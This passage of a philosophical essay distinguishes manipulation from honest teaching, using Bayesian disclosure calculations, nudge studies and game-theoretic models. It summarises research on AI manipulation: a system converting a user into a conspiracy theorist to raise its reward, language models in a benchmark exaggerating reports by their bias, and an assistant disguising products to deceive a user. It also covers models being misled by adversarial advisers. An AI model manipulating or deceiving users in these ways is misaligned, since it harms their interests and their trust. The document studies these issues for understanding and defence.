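Asking whether the influence depends on the learner's ignorance is more useful than asking whether it is hidden. Alan Strudler, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, comes close to this when he describes manipulation as operating through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it.

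### Calculating the effect of disclosure

For beliefs, we can calculate how much an influence depends on ignorance. The disclosure test compares two probabilities:

belief as taught = P(h | lesson, the policy the learner assumes)

belief after disclosure = P(h | lesson, the teacher's actual policy)

The prior and the records are the same in both, and only the likelihood changes.

Suppose the seller's policy is to show three successes whenever the file contains at least three. Ten patients will include at least three successes with probability 0.998 if the treatment succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and 0.617 if it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. A learner who knows the policy, but not what else is in the file, should therefore calculate

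P(70% | shown three successes) = (0.5 × 0.998) / (0.5 × 0.998 + 0.5 × 0.617) ≈ 0.618

If the seller did not disclose the policy, the buyer would assign a probability of 0.927 to the higher success rate. Three successes are 12.7 times as likely under the higher success rate as under the lower one in a random draw, but only 1.6 times as likely under the seller's policy.

The table compares the seller with two honest teachers. One draws three records at random. The other chooses them as deliberately as the seller does, but shows three successes only if most of the records are successes. If most are failures, she shows three failures, and if they are evenly split, she says so.

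| Policy | File | Belief as taught | Belief after disclosure | Belief from all ten records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | A | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.967 |
| Random draw, by bad luck | B | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.033 |
| Three successes whenever possible | A | 0.927 | 0.618 | 0.967 |
| Three successes whenever possible | B | 0.927 | 0.618 | 0.033 |
| Three records from the majority | A | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.967 |

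The seller fails with either file, even though with File A his learner ends up close to what the full record supports. The teacher who draws at random passes with either file, even when an unlucky draw from File B badly misleads the learner. The test therefore detects whether a belief depends on a false assumption about the teacher, not whether the belief is false. The second honest teacher also passes, and so is cleared of cherry-picking, because learning her policy should make the learner slightly more confident. He now knows that most of the other records support the same conclusion.

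How far a belief may fall before the lesson fails depends partly on the decision the learner bases on it. Learning the seller's secret would not change his decision if he would start the treatment at any probability above 0.5, but it would if he wanted at least 0.8.

In Bayesian pedagogy, a learner with a correct model of the teacher automatically passes this test. The likelihood in his calculation is already the teacher's policy, so disclosing that policy would change nothing. A learner who trusts a helpful teacher and reaches a credence of 0.994 will stay there after disclosure if she does choose as he supposes, but he should drop to 0.618 if she turns out to be the seller.

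A learner who recognises the seller from the start also passes, because he goes directly to 0.618 and has nothing left to discover. This seems right, since the seller tried to manipulate him and failed. The learner who heard the seller's announcement and ignored it fails, because his belief of 0.927 is still far from what the policy he knew about would justify.

### How people react to disclosure

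It would be simpler to tell people how someone influenced them and see whether they change their minds. Researchers have done this with nudges, and in several studies disclosure did not weaken the nudge as many critics expected. Ivanković and Engelen describe a study in which George Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a form about their future medical care had a preselected option. This did not significantly weaken the option's effect. *Defaults at Work*, a field experiment on standing desks, cites several other studies in which disclosing a nudge, its mechanism or its goal made no significant difference. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that people were more likely to go along with a default when the designers volunteered an explanation.

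Ivanković and Engelen offer two explanations for why a nudge might still work after people are told about it. People may accept its goal and so see no problem with it, or they may be unable to resist it even when they know about it, which is worrying. Sunstein suggests a third explanation, that people may not have paid attention to the disclosure. The results would look the same under all three. When disclosure does weaken a nudge, Ivanković and Engelen think this is probably a good thing, because it suggests that people found the nudge contrary to their own goals.

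These studies are about choices, and a default is not normally presented as evidence for anything. The rectangle game is closer to teaching, but people there also adjusted too little when they knew the clue provider was unhelpful. So a learner's actual reaction to disclosure doesn't reliably show whether he should have kept his belief, and the calculation is still necessary.

### Approval that the teacher produces

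The advantage of seeking the learner's approval afterwards is that the learner has experienced the whole process. But a teacher who can change the learner's beliefs may also be able to change the standards by which the learner judges that change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this problem in a formal model where an AI system acts on a person step by step. The person's cognitive state, θ, includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the reward function R_θ gives the score a person in that state would assign to each action. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. In one example, an assistant finds that it can satisfy Alice more easily by soothing her worries about her health than by helping her to eat better. She ends up sincerely satisfied, though at the start she would have been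 horrified by this outcome.

Their simplest example is Bob, a man whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown this content at −100. Once converted, he scores it at +100 and wants more. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 on the first step, breaks even on the second and is ahead from the third, so it will convert him if it has at least three steps. A system that uses only his final judgment will convert him even if it has just one step, because his original score no longer counts.

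The mathematics alone cannot show whether Bob's judgment is better before or after his conversion, so it cannot justify discounting the converted Bob's opinion. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can keep all the numbers and change the story so that the influence seems desirable. Bob might be a boy who hates music lessons until he has had a few.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system, and find a serious cost in each.

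| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving that development, and can still reward bad influence |
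| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no change to his natural development allowed | Rules out helpful influence and may leave little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Less capable, and can still reward influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which one |
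| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

The initial reward corresponds roughly to consent beforehand, and using it does not even reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, though he would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

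The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the total score that a person in state θ would expect to give. Among the policies that qualify, the system must choose one that it cannot improve for some θ without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. A teacher under this rule could change a pupil's mind only in ways that both the pupil who resists the lesson and the one who has absorbed it would welcome.

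Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, find this rule too conservative, because inaction always satisfies it. They think influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often good, and they would let a system pursue a person's well-being within certain limits. One limit, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events when he judges it from his final state. Another caps the conflict among his immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. The converted Bob might satisfy both, since he approves of what happened to him and his new outlook may be perfectly coherent, which was Christman's objection to coherence in 1991. Protecting Bob would then depend on Kanwal and Tran's other limits, which are meant to keep people's values well grounded in fact and to limit manipulation directly.

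Approval can also depend on how someone asks for it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested different wordings of a question about which of two paths people preferred. In one experiment the wording significantly shifted their answers, though not in the direction the researchers intended.

Beliefs are easier to deal with than preferences in one respect, because the disclosure test doesn't depend on the learner's own judgment of how his belief was formed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a person in their model cannot directly evaluate being changed from one state to another, which is what that judgment would require. The test starts instead from the prior the learner had *before* the lesson and calculates what the lesson should have done to it. The result is the same even if a converted Bob dismisses the disclosure as part of the conspiracy. But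 if the same teacher produced that prior in earlier lessons, the calculation has to go back further, as it would for the speaker in *Trust Me* who spent two months earning the listener's trust. Christman's advice to look at the whole history applies to beliefs as well.

### Children

Young children cannot usefully consent to a teaching method, and their later approval is suspect because their upbringing helped form the standards they will judge it by. It is also hard to say what a child would endorse if fully informed, because a seven-year-old who knew that much would hardly think like a seven-year-old.

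The disclosure test works better if we postpone it until the child is old enough to understand what is disclosed. An adult who learns that her teacher drilled her in multiplication because drilling was quick will still believe that seven eights are fifty-six, since she can now check it. An adult who learns why her parents told her about Father Christmas has no reason to keep believing in him. Yet she may be glad they did it and tell her own children the same story. Her approval is a good reason not to blame her parents, but they still deceived her.

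Values are harder to assess because we have no full record to check a child's values against. We are left with something like Christman's later question of whether sustained reflection would alienate her from them. This standard is lenient enough that a contented member of a closed sect might meet it. Comparing the child with an uninfluenced one does not help, because parents who do nothing also shape their children. Carroll and colleagues concede that even for an AI system, it can be difficult to say what inaction would be.

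### Surprises and consent in advance

Some good lessons would be worse if the teacher revealed the plan beforehand. For example, a physics teacher drops one ball and, at the same moment and from the same height, flicks another sideways. She chose this demonstration because pupils who expect the dropped ball to land first will see that they are wrong when the two land together. If she had warned the class that their first answer would be wrong, they might have changed it without giving up the idea behind it.

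The lesson works only if the pupils don't know at the time why the teacher chose it, but they can find out afterwards and still have good reason to believe what they saw, especially if they repeat it themselves. The disclosure test should therefore be whether the belief would *survive* disclosure, not whether it would have formed if the teacher had explained her choice first. The Mandarin's *Cass Sunstein's Bill of Rights for Nudging* reports that Sunstein takes a similar view of government experiments. He accepts that officials cannot tell people during a randomised trial that they are in one, but insists that officials owe them an explanation afterwards.

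Ivanković and Engelen discuss painting fake potholes on a road to make drivers slow down before a dangerous curve. A driver stops believing in the hole once he learns it is painted, so the belief fails the test. Ivanković and Engelen still defend the practice because lives are at stake. A physics teacher who showed a film of a demonstration that worked in only one rehearsal out of ten would also fail the test, but would not have that justification.

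One could answer that learners can consent to surprises in advance. The physics teacher might tell her class in September that some demonstrations will be designed to prove them wrong, without saying which. Ivanković and Engelen think general information like this suffices for people who are watchful enough to recognise the particular cases.

Whether advance consent is enough depends on how precisely the teacher describes the policy. If the seller says, "I will show you three successes whenever I can", a learner who agrees should raise their confidence no higher than 0.618, and the consent adds nothing to the disclosure. If he says only, "I will choose some useful records", the learner may agree and still raise their confidence to 0.927, and an honest teacher could have said the same thing. Advance consent is most useful when learners can know the rule without knowing the particular lesson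 and knowing the rule would not weaken the evidence, as in the physics demonstrations.

People also change their minds about what they have agreed to. In another version of Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. It is not obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. In teaching, a reasonable compromise is to let learners agree to wait for an explanation without requiring them to give up the right to one.

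Consent cannot turn a poor reason for a belief into a good one. Christman holds that for any process that seems to subvert autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants it to shape her choices. For instance, a nervous speaker might hire a hypnotist to convince him that he is brilliant. He would have no complaint against the hypnotist, but the hypnosis would give him no new evidence that he is brilliant.

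## What does the teacher stand to gain?

A farmer can seldom find out how a guide chose which plots to show him, but he can often find out who pays the guide. If the guide is a salesman on commission, most people would want to know that before looking at the plants, and would trust him less once they knew. So perhaps a teacher becomes a manipulator when she gains from the learner's belief whether or not it is well founded.

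A charge of this kind might concern a teacher's incentive, her intention or her care. Her *incentive* is whatever she stands to gain, such as money, votes or exam results, that depends on what the learner believes. Her *intention* is what she is trying to bring about. *Care* means minding whether the learner has good reasons for the belief. In a typical salesman all three suggest manipulation, but in other teachers they can differ. Suppose the county adviser inherits shares in the fertiliser company. He now has an incentive to show winning plots, but he still draws four at random and manipulates nobody. A zealot who teaches a creed for nothing has the intention without the incentive. The farmer's sister profits only if her brother does, and she wants him to believe something true, but she lacks care because she doesn't mind if he is convinced by four hand-picked plots.

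### Intention and carelessness

Snook defined indoctrination by the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. This could mean that the belief should withstand any evidence the pupil meets later, which is what a sect leader wants. It could also mean that the pupil should hold the belief whatever the evidence is now. The seller wants this, so he shows three successes from either file, and he only needs the belief to last until the learner has paid. On the first reading, Snook's definition does not cover the seller, which is reasonable for a definition of indoctrination but would be a serious gap in a definition of manipulation.

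Sincere dogmatists are a problem for Snook's account, as are schools that indoctrinate without anyone intending it. A teacher who drills a doctrine into her class normally thinks the evidence supports it, so she may never intend her students to believe it regardless of the evidence.

Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence requires less. On his view, a manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons there may be for it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar view from the philosopher Marcia Baron, that a manipulator need not be aware of an intention to manipulate, as long as he intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how. Both the zealot and the sister are careless in Klenk's sense, however sure they are of their conclusions.

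The carelessness criterion may seem to count some innocent teachers as manipulators. A teacher might set the seven times table to a catchy tune because it sticks, though the tune gives children no reason to think that seven eights are fifty-six. Klenk could borrow Scheffler's answer, that the teacher would explain the sum to any child who asked, but the verdict then depends on what she would do rather than on what she does.

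### From the lesson to the payoff

Incentives are easier to write down than states of mind. Carroll and Chan's paper, which is separate from the work on Bob and the conspiracy videos, describes a tool for this called a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram shows the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the utility that training pushes the system to increase, with arrows running from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. For example, a recommender system's choice of posts changes the user's state, which affects how much reward the system can collect later. If the system maximises total reward over time, it has an incentive to change its users.

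The seller of the medical treatment has a simple diagram:

records shown → learner's belief → purchase → commission

Now suppose a hospital pays a teacher according to how close the learner's belief comes to what all ten records support. Her diagram has an extra arrow, from the file:

records shown → learner's belief → closeness to the file → bonus

contents of the file → closeness to the file

Both teachers' payoffs depend on what the learner believes, so both have an incentive to control that belief. A rule against such incentives would therefore ban paying people to teach. A better test is whether the payoff also depends on the evidence. The seller's payoff does not, so the file matters to him only for the successes it contains.

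If the teacher earned a flat salary, his pay wouldn't depend on what the learner believes, so he would have no financial reason to mislead the learner or to teach him anything. Carroll and colleagues list similar measures for AI systems. Designers can restrict what a system is able to affect, penalise it for influencing people, or train it on a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which its outputs don't change certain parts of the user's state.

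An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to exploit the incentive if it has too little data or training. A language model trained to imitate internet text may pick up manipulative habits from the people who wrote it, even if its objective does not reward influencing anyone. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice.

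They say that a system *intends* a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One way to check, taken from work by Kenton and others on what makes something an agent, is to change what the system's actions lead to and see whether it adapts. The same check works on people. We could tell the seller that the commission has moved to a rival treatment and see whether he starts showing failures. The adviser with the inherited shares would keep drawing at random whatever happened to the share price. Other definitions of intent require access to the system's utility function and its model of the world, neither of which is easy to find in a language model.

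### Three records from a teacher paid for accuracy

The hospital's teacher may show only three of her ten records. She does best by choosing all three from the majority outcome, a policy that has already passed the disclosure test. If six records are successes and four are failures, the whole file supports a probability of 0.845 for the higher success rate. A learner who took three successes at face value would arrive at 0.927, while one shown two successes and a failure would arrive at 0.70, which is further from 0.845.

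A learner who knows how the hospital pays her can work this policy out. He then has to ask how likely it is that ten patients include six or more successes. The chance is 0.850 if the treatment succeeds 70 per cent of the time and 0.047 if it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. With one more digit, to avoid a rounding error:

P(70% | shown three successes) = (0.5 × 0.8497) / (0.5 × 0.8497 + 0.5 × 0.0473) ≈ 0.947

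The same three records support only 0.618 when they come from a seller on commission. The two payment schemes make different policies worthwhile, so the learner can tell from the scheme how much the seven missing records should worry him.

The learner usually won't know which scheme applies. If he thinks that one in ten of the teachers who claim to work for accuracy is secretly on commission, his confidence after seeing three successes should be 0.892, which is lower than it would be for a random draw. If he thinks half are, it should be 0.736. An honest teacher therefore has good reason to publish her contract.

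### When the learner can only listen

The seller in this example can leave records out but can't forge them. Someone who offers only words is less constrained, and a known conflict of interest limits how much he can teach even a perfectly rational listener. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out this limit in 1982.

Suppose the best dose of fertiliser for a field is between 0 and 100 kilos, and the farmer starts out thinking every amount is equally likely. The salesman knows the best dose, but he earns a commission and wants the farmer to use 12 kilos more. The farmer knows the salesman wants this. If the farmer believed whatever number he heard, the salesman would add 12. If the farmer expected this and subtracted 12, the salesman would add 24, and so on, which means no exact figure is credible.

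The farmer can trust a vaguer statement. Suppose the salesman says only whether the best dose is below or above 26 kilos, and the farmer uses the middle of that range, which is 13 or 63. If the best dose is exactly 26, the salesman would like the farmer to use 38, which is equally far from 13 and 63. He prefers 13 if the best dose is any lower and 63 if it is any higher, so he has no reason to lie.

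In general, put the dose on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the salesman's bias b. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, derive the limit from the condition that the salesman must be indifferent at every boundary between two messages. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the shortest has length ℓ, then N intervals fill the scale when

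Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if N(N − 1) is less than 1/(2b). For a bias of 0.12 that limit is about 4.2, which allows at most two messages. A bias of 0.04 allows up to four, and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the farmer can learn nothing by listening. Whenever more than one message is possible, there are also less informative equilibria, including one in which the farmer ignores everything he hears.

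With two messages, the farmer's typical error is about 19 kilos, compared with 29 if they never spoke. The salesman loses too, because on average he would be better off if he could make the farmer believe the exact truth. Neither man is wrong about the other's motives, and the farmer believes just what he should. A conflict of interest can therefore spoil teaching without any manipulation.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used these limits as a benchmark for language models in the role of the salesman. They gave eight models the state, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for one short message to the receiver. They logged 39,569 messages, counting those from the variations. The table compares the informativeness of the messages with that of the most informative equilibrium, on a scale where 1 means the messages reveal the state completely. The averages leave out Llama 3.3, which too often failed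 to follow the required format.

| Bias | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Informativeness in equilibrium | Informativeness of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported the true number plus their bias, rather than giving a vague answer. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, or telling them that honesty mattered, made almost no difference.

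Some of the models could produce the vaguer messages when prompted. When the researchers told each model how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models named a correct one in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, and the other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that vagueness would not have helped the models in this set-up. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, so it subtracted the exaggeration. The results don't show what the models would do if vagueness helped them.

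Calling these advisers truthful is also generous. An adviser who knows the answer is 0.30 and announces 0.42 has stated a falsehood, and a listener who believed it would hold exactly the belief the adviser wanted. The messages are harmless only to a listener who knows the adviser's bias and corrects for it.

### How people discount interested advice

Psychologists call this kind of correction *vigilance*, meaning that a listener discounts what a speaker says according to the speaker's competence, intentions and incentives. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, built a Bayesian model of the part that concerns motives. The listener assumes that the speaker weighs two payoffs from any action a that the listener might take:

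joint payoff = λ × (listener's payoff from a) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's payoff from a)

λ measures how much a speaker considers the listener, from 0 (he considers only himself) to 1 (he considers only the listener). Speakers tend to say what should lead a trusting listener to act in ways that yield a high joint payoff. A vigilant listener reasons backwards from what he has heard. If a selfish speaker would have recommended a credit card for a bonus whether or not the card was good, the recommendation is hardly evidence that it is. In the simulations, listeners who were sure that a speaker was purely selfish learned nothing from him, while a bonus did not affect listeners' trust in a purely altruistic speaker.

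Oktar and colleagues asked 77 people to imagine a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a card. The speaker would receive nothing, 10 dollars, 100 dollars or 1,000 dollars for a successful referral. People trusted closer acquaintances more and became more sceptical when the speaker stood to gain. Some ratings fell below neutral when the speaker was a stranger, which suggests people suspected that the card was bad for them.

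*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger preregistered experiments, with similar stories about credit cards, estate agents and doctors. In the first, with 626 people, a bigger incentive lowered trust, but less so when the speaker seemed benevolent. The model's average predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.94 to 0.99, though the mean correlation for individual participants was only 0.60. This does not prove that people reason as the model does, because a crude rule that subtracts the speaker's incentive from his benevolence fitted the answers slightly better overall.

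The second experiment could distinguish the Bayesian model from the crude rule because the speaker's interests were now aligned with the listener's. For example, the card company split the referral bonus between them, and drug companies paid doctors according to how well earlier patients had done. Among 555 people, higher incentives now raised trust, as the Bayesian model predicts. The crude rule predicts the opposite and did badly. People seem to consider whether a speaker's gain conflicts with their own interests, rather than just counting it against the speaker. However, participants had help understanding the incentives that people rarely get with real contracts. The researchers explained the shared payoffs, tested participants on them, corrected their mistakes and explained again, then excluded 83 people who still had not understood.

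### Language models as listeners

AI systems increasingly read advertisements and take advice on people's behalf, so they need vigilance too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, began with a test in which two players estimate how many more blue than yellow circles a picture contains. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the other player's answer when they had "spied" it than when that player had offered it as advice. This is sensible, because nobody chose the spied answer to influence them.

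The researchers next tested the language models on the stories about cards, houses and medicines. They had each language model rate how benevolent the speaker was and how attractive the incentive was, then put these ratings into the Bayesian model and compared its predictions with the language model's trust in the advice. For the four leading models without built-in reasoning, the correlations ranged from 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.91 for GPT-4o. The correlations were lower for reasoning models, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

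Wu and colleagues then used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Here the correlations were all below 0.2, and some were about zero. Telling the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. The models also did worse with longer transcripts, perhaps because the sales talk obscured the motive behind it.

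A low correlation with the Bayesian model doesn't necessarily show gullibility, because the model accounts only for motives. A transcript also describes the product, and a listener who paid attention to that description could depart from the model for good reasons.

These systems are all old now, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, practical tasks such as choosing the best online deal among listings that included a scam. Another model sent them suggestions. When this adviser was trying to mislead them, the models' success rate fell by an average of 41 percentage points, from a baseline of around 70 per cent. Yet when asked to rate the suggested actions, the models generally recognised the harmful ones, which suggests that they could judge the advice but often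 did not do so before following it.

Reminding the models that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points. A procedure that made them evaluate each suggestion separately and keep a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness recovered 36. Both measures also lowered their performance by about 16 points when the adviser was helpful. There were only 24 tasks, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but any learner who can't tell an honest teacher from a seller faces the same trade-off.

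### Concealment by someone on your side

A teacher who wants exactly what the learner wants can still have a reason to hide things, so separate incentives aren't the whole problem. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an AI assistant share one payoff, but only the person knows exactly what it rewards. In the partially observable kind, each may see things that the other can't.

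In one example, a woman wants to install a piece of software that exists in ten versions, and she asks her computer's assistant for a list. Some versions will not work with the other programs on the machine, and only the assistant can see which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then picks one, and they both score a point if it works. The assistant's best policy is to delete every version that would fail, which hides true information from her but leaves her better off.

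Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action *interfering* if another action would have told the person more while having the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. In this game, every optimal solution includes interfering actions. They are unnecessary if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can freely tell her everything it knows. In practice, explanations take time and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues doubt that a chat window would remove the problem entirely.

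The verdict also changes if we judge the assistant's policy instead of its single actions. Someone who knows the policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because she can see which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution with no interference at the level of policy. The teacher who shows three records from the majority is similar, since a learner who knows the teacher's policy gets information from what is withheld. Both the assistant and the teacher would pass the disclosure test.

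That proof assumes a person who responds optimally to the assistant, but real people make mistakes. In another example, a simulated user must choose between two settings. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth nothing. The manual lists the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting. The user makes more mistakes when she thinks less is at stake. With the summary, she always expects the better setting to be worth 4, and she earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she earns 3.86 on average, because she makes more mistakes when she learns that the difference is small. An assistant that wants her to do well will therefore give her the summary, and many teachers leave things out for much the same reason.

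In a third, more troubling example, an assistant wants to find out which of two types of computer a user prefers, but both machines on offer are the same type. So it makes one look like the other type and watches which she picks. It deceives her, even though it does so to serve her better later.

People who share a listener's goals also have a reason to distort the truth when the listener is wary of advisers in general. In *Paternalistic Persuasion*, Ballyk (2024) studied this with a game about three plant pots, one of which contains a seed. The chooser wants to turn on the sprinkler closest to the seed. Sprinkler 1 is the default, and the seed is in pot 1 with probability 0.45, pot 2 with 0.35 and pot 3 with 0.20. One time in three, the chooser gets a recommendation from an adviser who knows where the seed is and earns the same as the chooser. Otherwise, the recommendation comes from a computer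 that always recommends sprinkler 3.

A chooser who hears "3" should ignore it, because the computer is too likely to be the source. So if the seed is in pot 3 and the adviser says so, she will stay with sprinkler 1 and they will each get 10 dollars. If he says 2 instead, she will believe him, the seed will get some water, and they will each get 13 dollars.

In the laboratory, about 70 per cent of choosers in an average round accepted a 2 and rejected a 3. But only 21 per cent of the 67 advisers shaded the truth in the first round, and 63 per cent always gave the true pot. After 20 rounds with feedback, 45 per cent shaded it. In a final round, advisers could make their recommendation depend on how the chooser would respond, and 78 per cent said 2 to a chooser who would reject a 3. Ballyk concludes that most of the truthful advisers had not thought about how the chooser would react. Some may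 have disliked saying something false, but evidently few disliked it enough to give up three dollars each.

A chooser who understands the game isn't fooled by this. She knows that only the human adviser ever says 2, and that he says it for both pot 2 and pot 3, so she should give pot 2 a probability of 0.64. A chooser who takes the recommendation literally will be certain of pot 2 and will be wrong about a third of the time. Learning the adviser's rule would change her belief, but she would still choose sprinkler 2. The adviser wanted only what she wanted, but the computer's bad reputation made a truthful recommendation useless to both of them.

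### Teaching well for the money

So shared goals neither guarantee open teaching nor are required for it, as the algebra tutor who cares only about being paid for exam passes shows. He is a manipulator by Gorin's test but may not be by Klenk's, because he does care whether his methods give pupils reasons. He cares only because his income depends on it, but it is not obvious that he has to care about it for its own sake.

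A paid teacher's pupils have little to complain about if they can follow each step and would keep their beliefs after finding out about the fee. Ho and colleagues paid demonstrators a bonus when their partners did well, and these demonstrators took more trouble to be clear, so the bonus was not a corrupting influence. The experiment suggests that a sensible learner will trust a teacher more on hearing that he is paid when his learners do well.

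Much depends on what the parents pay for. An exam pass is only a proxy for understanding algebra. If the same questions come up every year, the easiest way to earn the fee may be to have pupils memorise the answers, and a tutor who cares only about the fee will do that. A teacher who cared about the pupils' reasons for their answers would at least hesitate.

The hospital's teacher has the same weakness. As long as the hospital pays her for accuracy, a learner who knows this can rely on the three successes she shows him and assign probability 0.947 to the higher success rate, whatever she thinks of him. If the hospital moves her to a commission and she works only for pay, she will show three successes whenever the file contains them. The learner should then lower his probability to 0.618, but if nobody tells him about the new contract, he will keep it at 0.947.

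## Can the learner reach the belief without the teacher?

The hospital teacher's change of contract would hardly matter to a learner who could read the other seven records himself. So perhaps we should judge a lesson by what it leaves the learner able to do. On this criterion, a lesson is good teaching rather than manipulation if the learner could also reach the belief from the evidence without the teacher, and if the lesson leaves him able to revise that belief when he meets new evidence.

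### Minds closed to later evidence

*Outcome theories* of indoctrination concentrate on whether the learner can still revise the belief. The philosopher of education Harvey Siegel holds one version, which Lang (2009) quotes and criticises in *The DDI, ESK, and ME*. According to Siegel, someone who holds a belief evidentially will respond to good reasons for or against it, even if he has none yet, while someone who holds it non-evidentially will not respond to reasons at all. Siegel thinks that indoctrination produces non-evidential belief, and that an indoctrinated person is "in an important sense the prisoner of" his convictions.

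Siegel holds that a teacher can indoctrinate pupils with truths as well as falsehoods. On his account, drilling multiplication tables is not indoctrination, because a child who has learned them by chanting will still listen if someone lays out seven rows of eight counters and asks her to check.

An outcome theory can also cover indoctrinators who argue well and force nobody to listen. Ranalli quotes Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, who observe that some victims voluntarily enter the place where they are indoctrinated. Ranalli's own example is Islamic State instructors, who teach recruits that disbelief is wrong. The recruits have learned to ignore other possibilities that they have good reason to consider.

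If the mark of indoctrination is dogmatism, we need to know which challenges are *relevant*, meaning that it is dogmatic to dismiss them. Philosophers disagree about this. Some count only challenges that are objectively likely to be true. On that view, a pupil who won't listen to flat-earth arguments isn't dogmatic, but nobody can apply the test without first knowing which challenges are likely to be true. Others count any challenge that the believer has good reason to think likely. The same pupil might then be dogmatic if she still won't listen after a clever friend shows her an argument she can't answer.

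Closed minds also arise without a teacher. The farmer who distrusts anything in print may have come to that view after one bad purchase, without being indoctrinated. Defenders of outcome theories can reply that a closed mind counts as indoctrination only if teaching produced it. But to find out whether it did, we need to know how the learner would have judged the evidence without the teaching. The reply also implies that a teacher who merely exploits an already closed mind, as the farmer's sister did, does not indoctrinate.

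This criterion also misses the seller with File B. His learner gives the higher success rate a probability of 0.927, but would lower it to 0.033 if he saw the seven failures. The learner is open to this evidence but hasn't seen it. The seller may not be an indoctrinator, but he is still a manipulator, so we need a measure that compares the learner's belief with the one he would form if he had all the records.

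A measure might also be more useful in practice. Indoctrination is usually defined as teaching that stunts rationality or produces beliefs not based on evidence. Lang reviewed the literature and found no recorded case in which anyone had used this definition to identify particular indoctrinators, or in which it had led indoctrinators to teach differently.

### The learner's inner state

*Teaching to Learn* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2020) proposes such a measure. In the paper, a learner tries to choose a model θ that describes a dataset D. The teacher knows a better model, θ*. At each step she makes a suggestion, which the learner accepts or rejects before updating his choice. A function d measures how far apart two models are, and equals zero only if they are the same.

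Here the learning rule can change, whereas most work on machine teaching assumes it is fixed. The learner has an *inner state* z, which consists of his preferences among models and his procedure for turning data into a model. For a Bayesian learner, these are his prior and Bayes' rule. The teacher can't see z, but she can infer it from the suggestions he accepts, and her actions may change it. Her problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process.

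Çelikok and colleagues define the *manipulation level* of a learner in state z towards a model θ as

Manip(z, D, θ) = d(Alg_z(D), θ)

where Alg_z(D) is the model that the learner would choose if he had the whole dataset and no teacher. If the teacher has led him to θ, the manipulation level is the distance between what she taught him and what he would have concluded alone. When the distance is zero, they call the inner state *enlightened* for that dataset and that model.

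Their first proposition concerns a learner whose state is not enlightened towards θ* and has no chance of becoming so, because his biases are permanent or because the teacher does nothing about them. According to the proposition, either his manipulation level towards θ* is above zero or he could have ended up with a better model. As stated, this is close to trivial, since an unenlightened learner's manipulation level towards θ* is above zero by definition.

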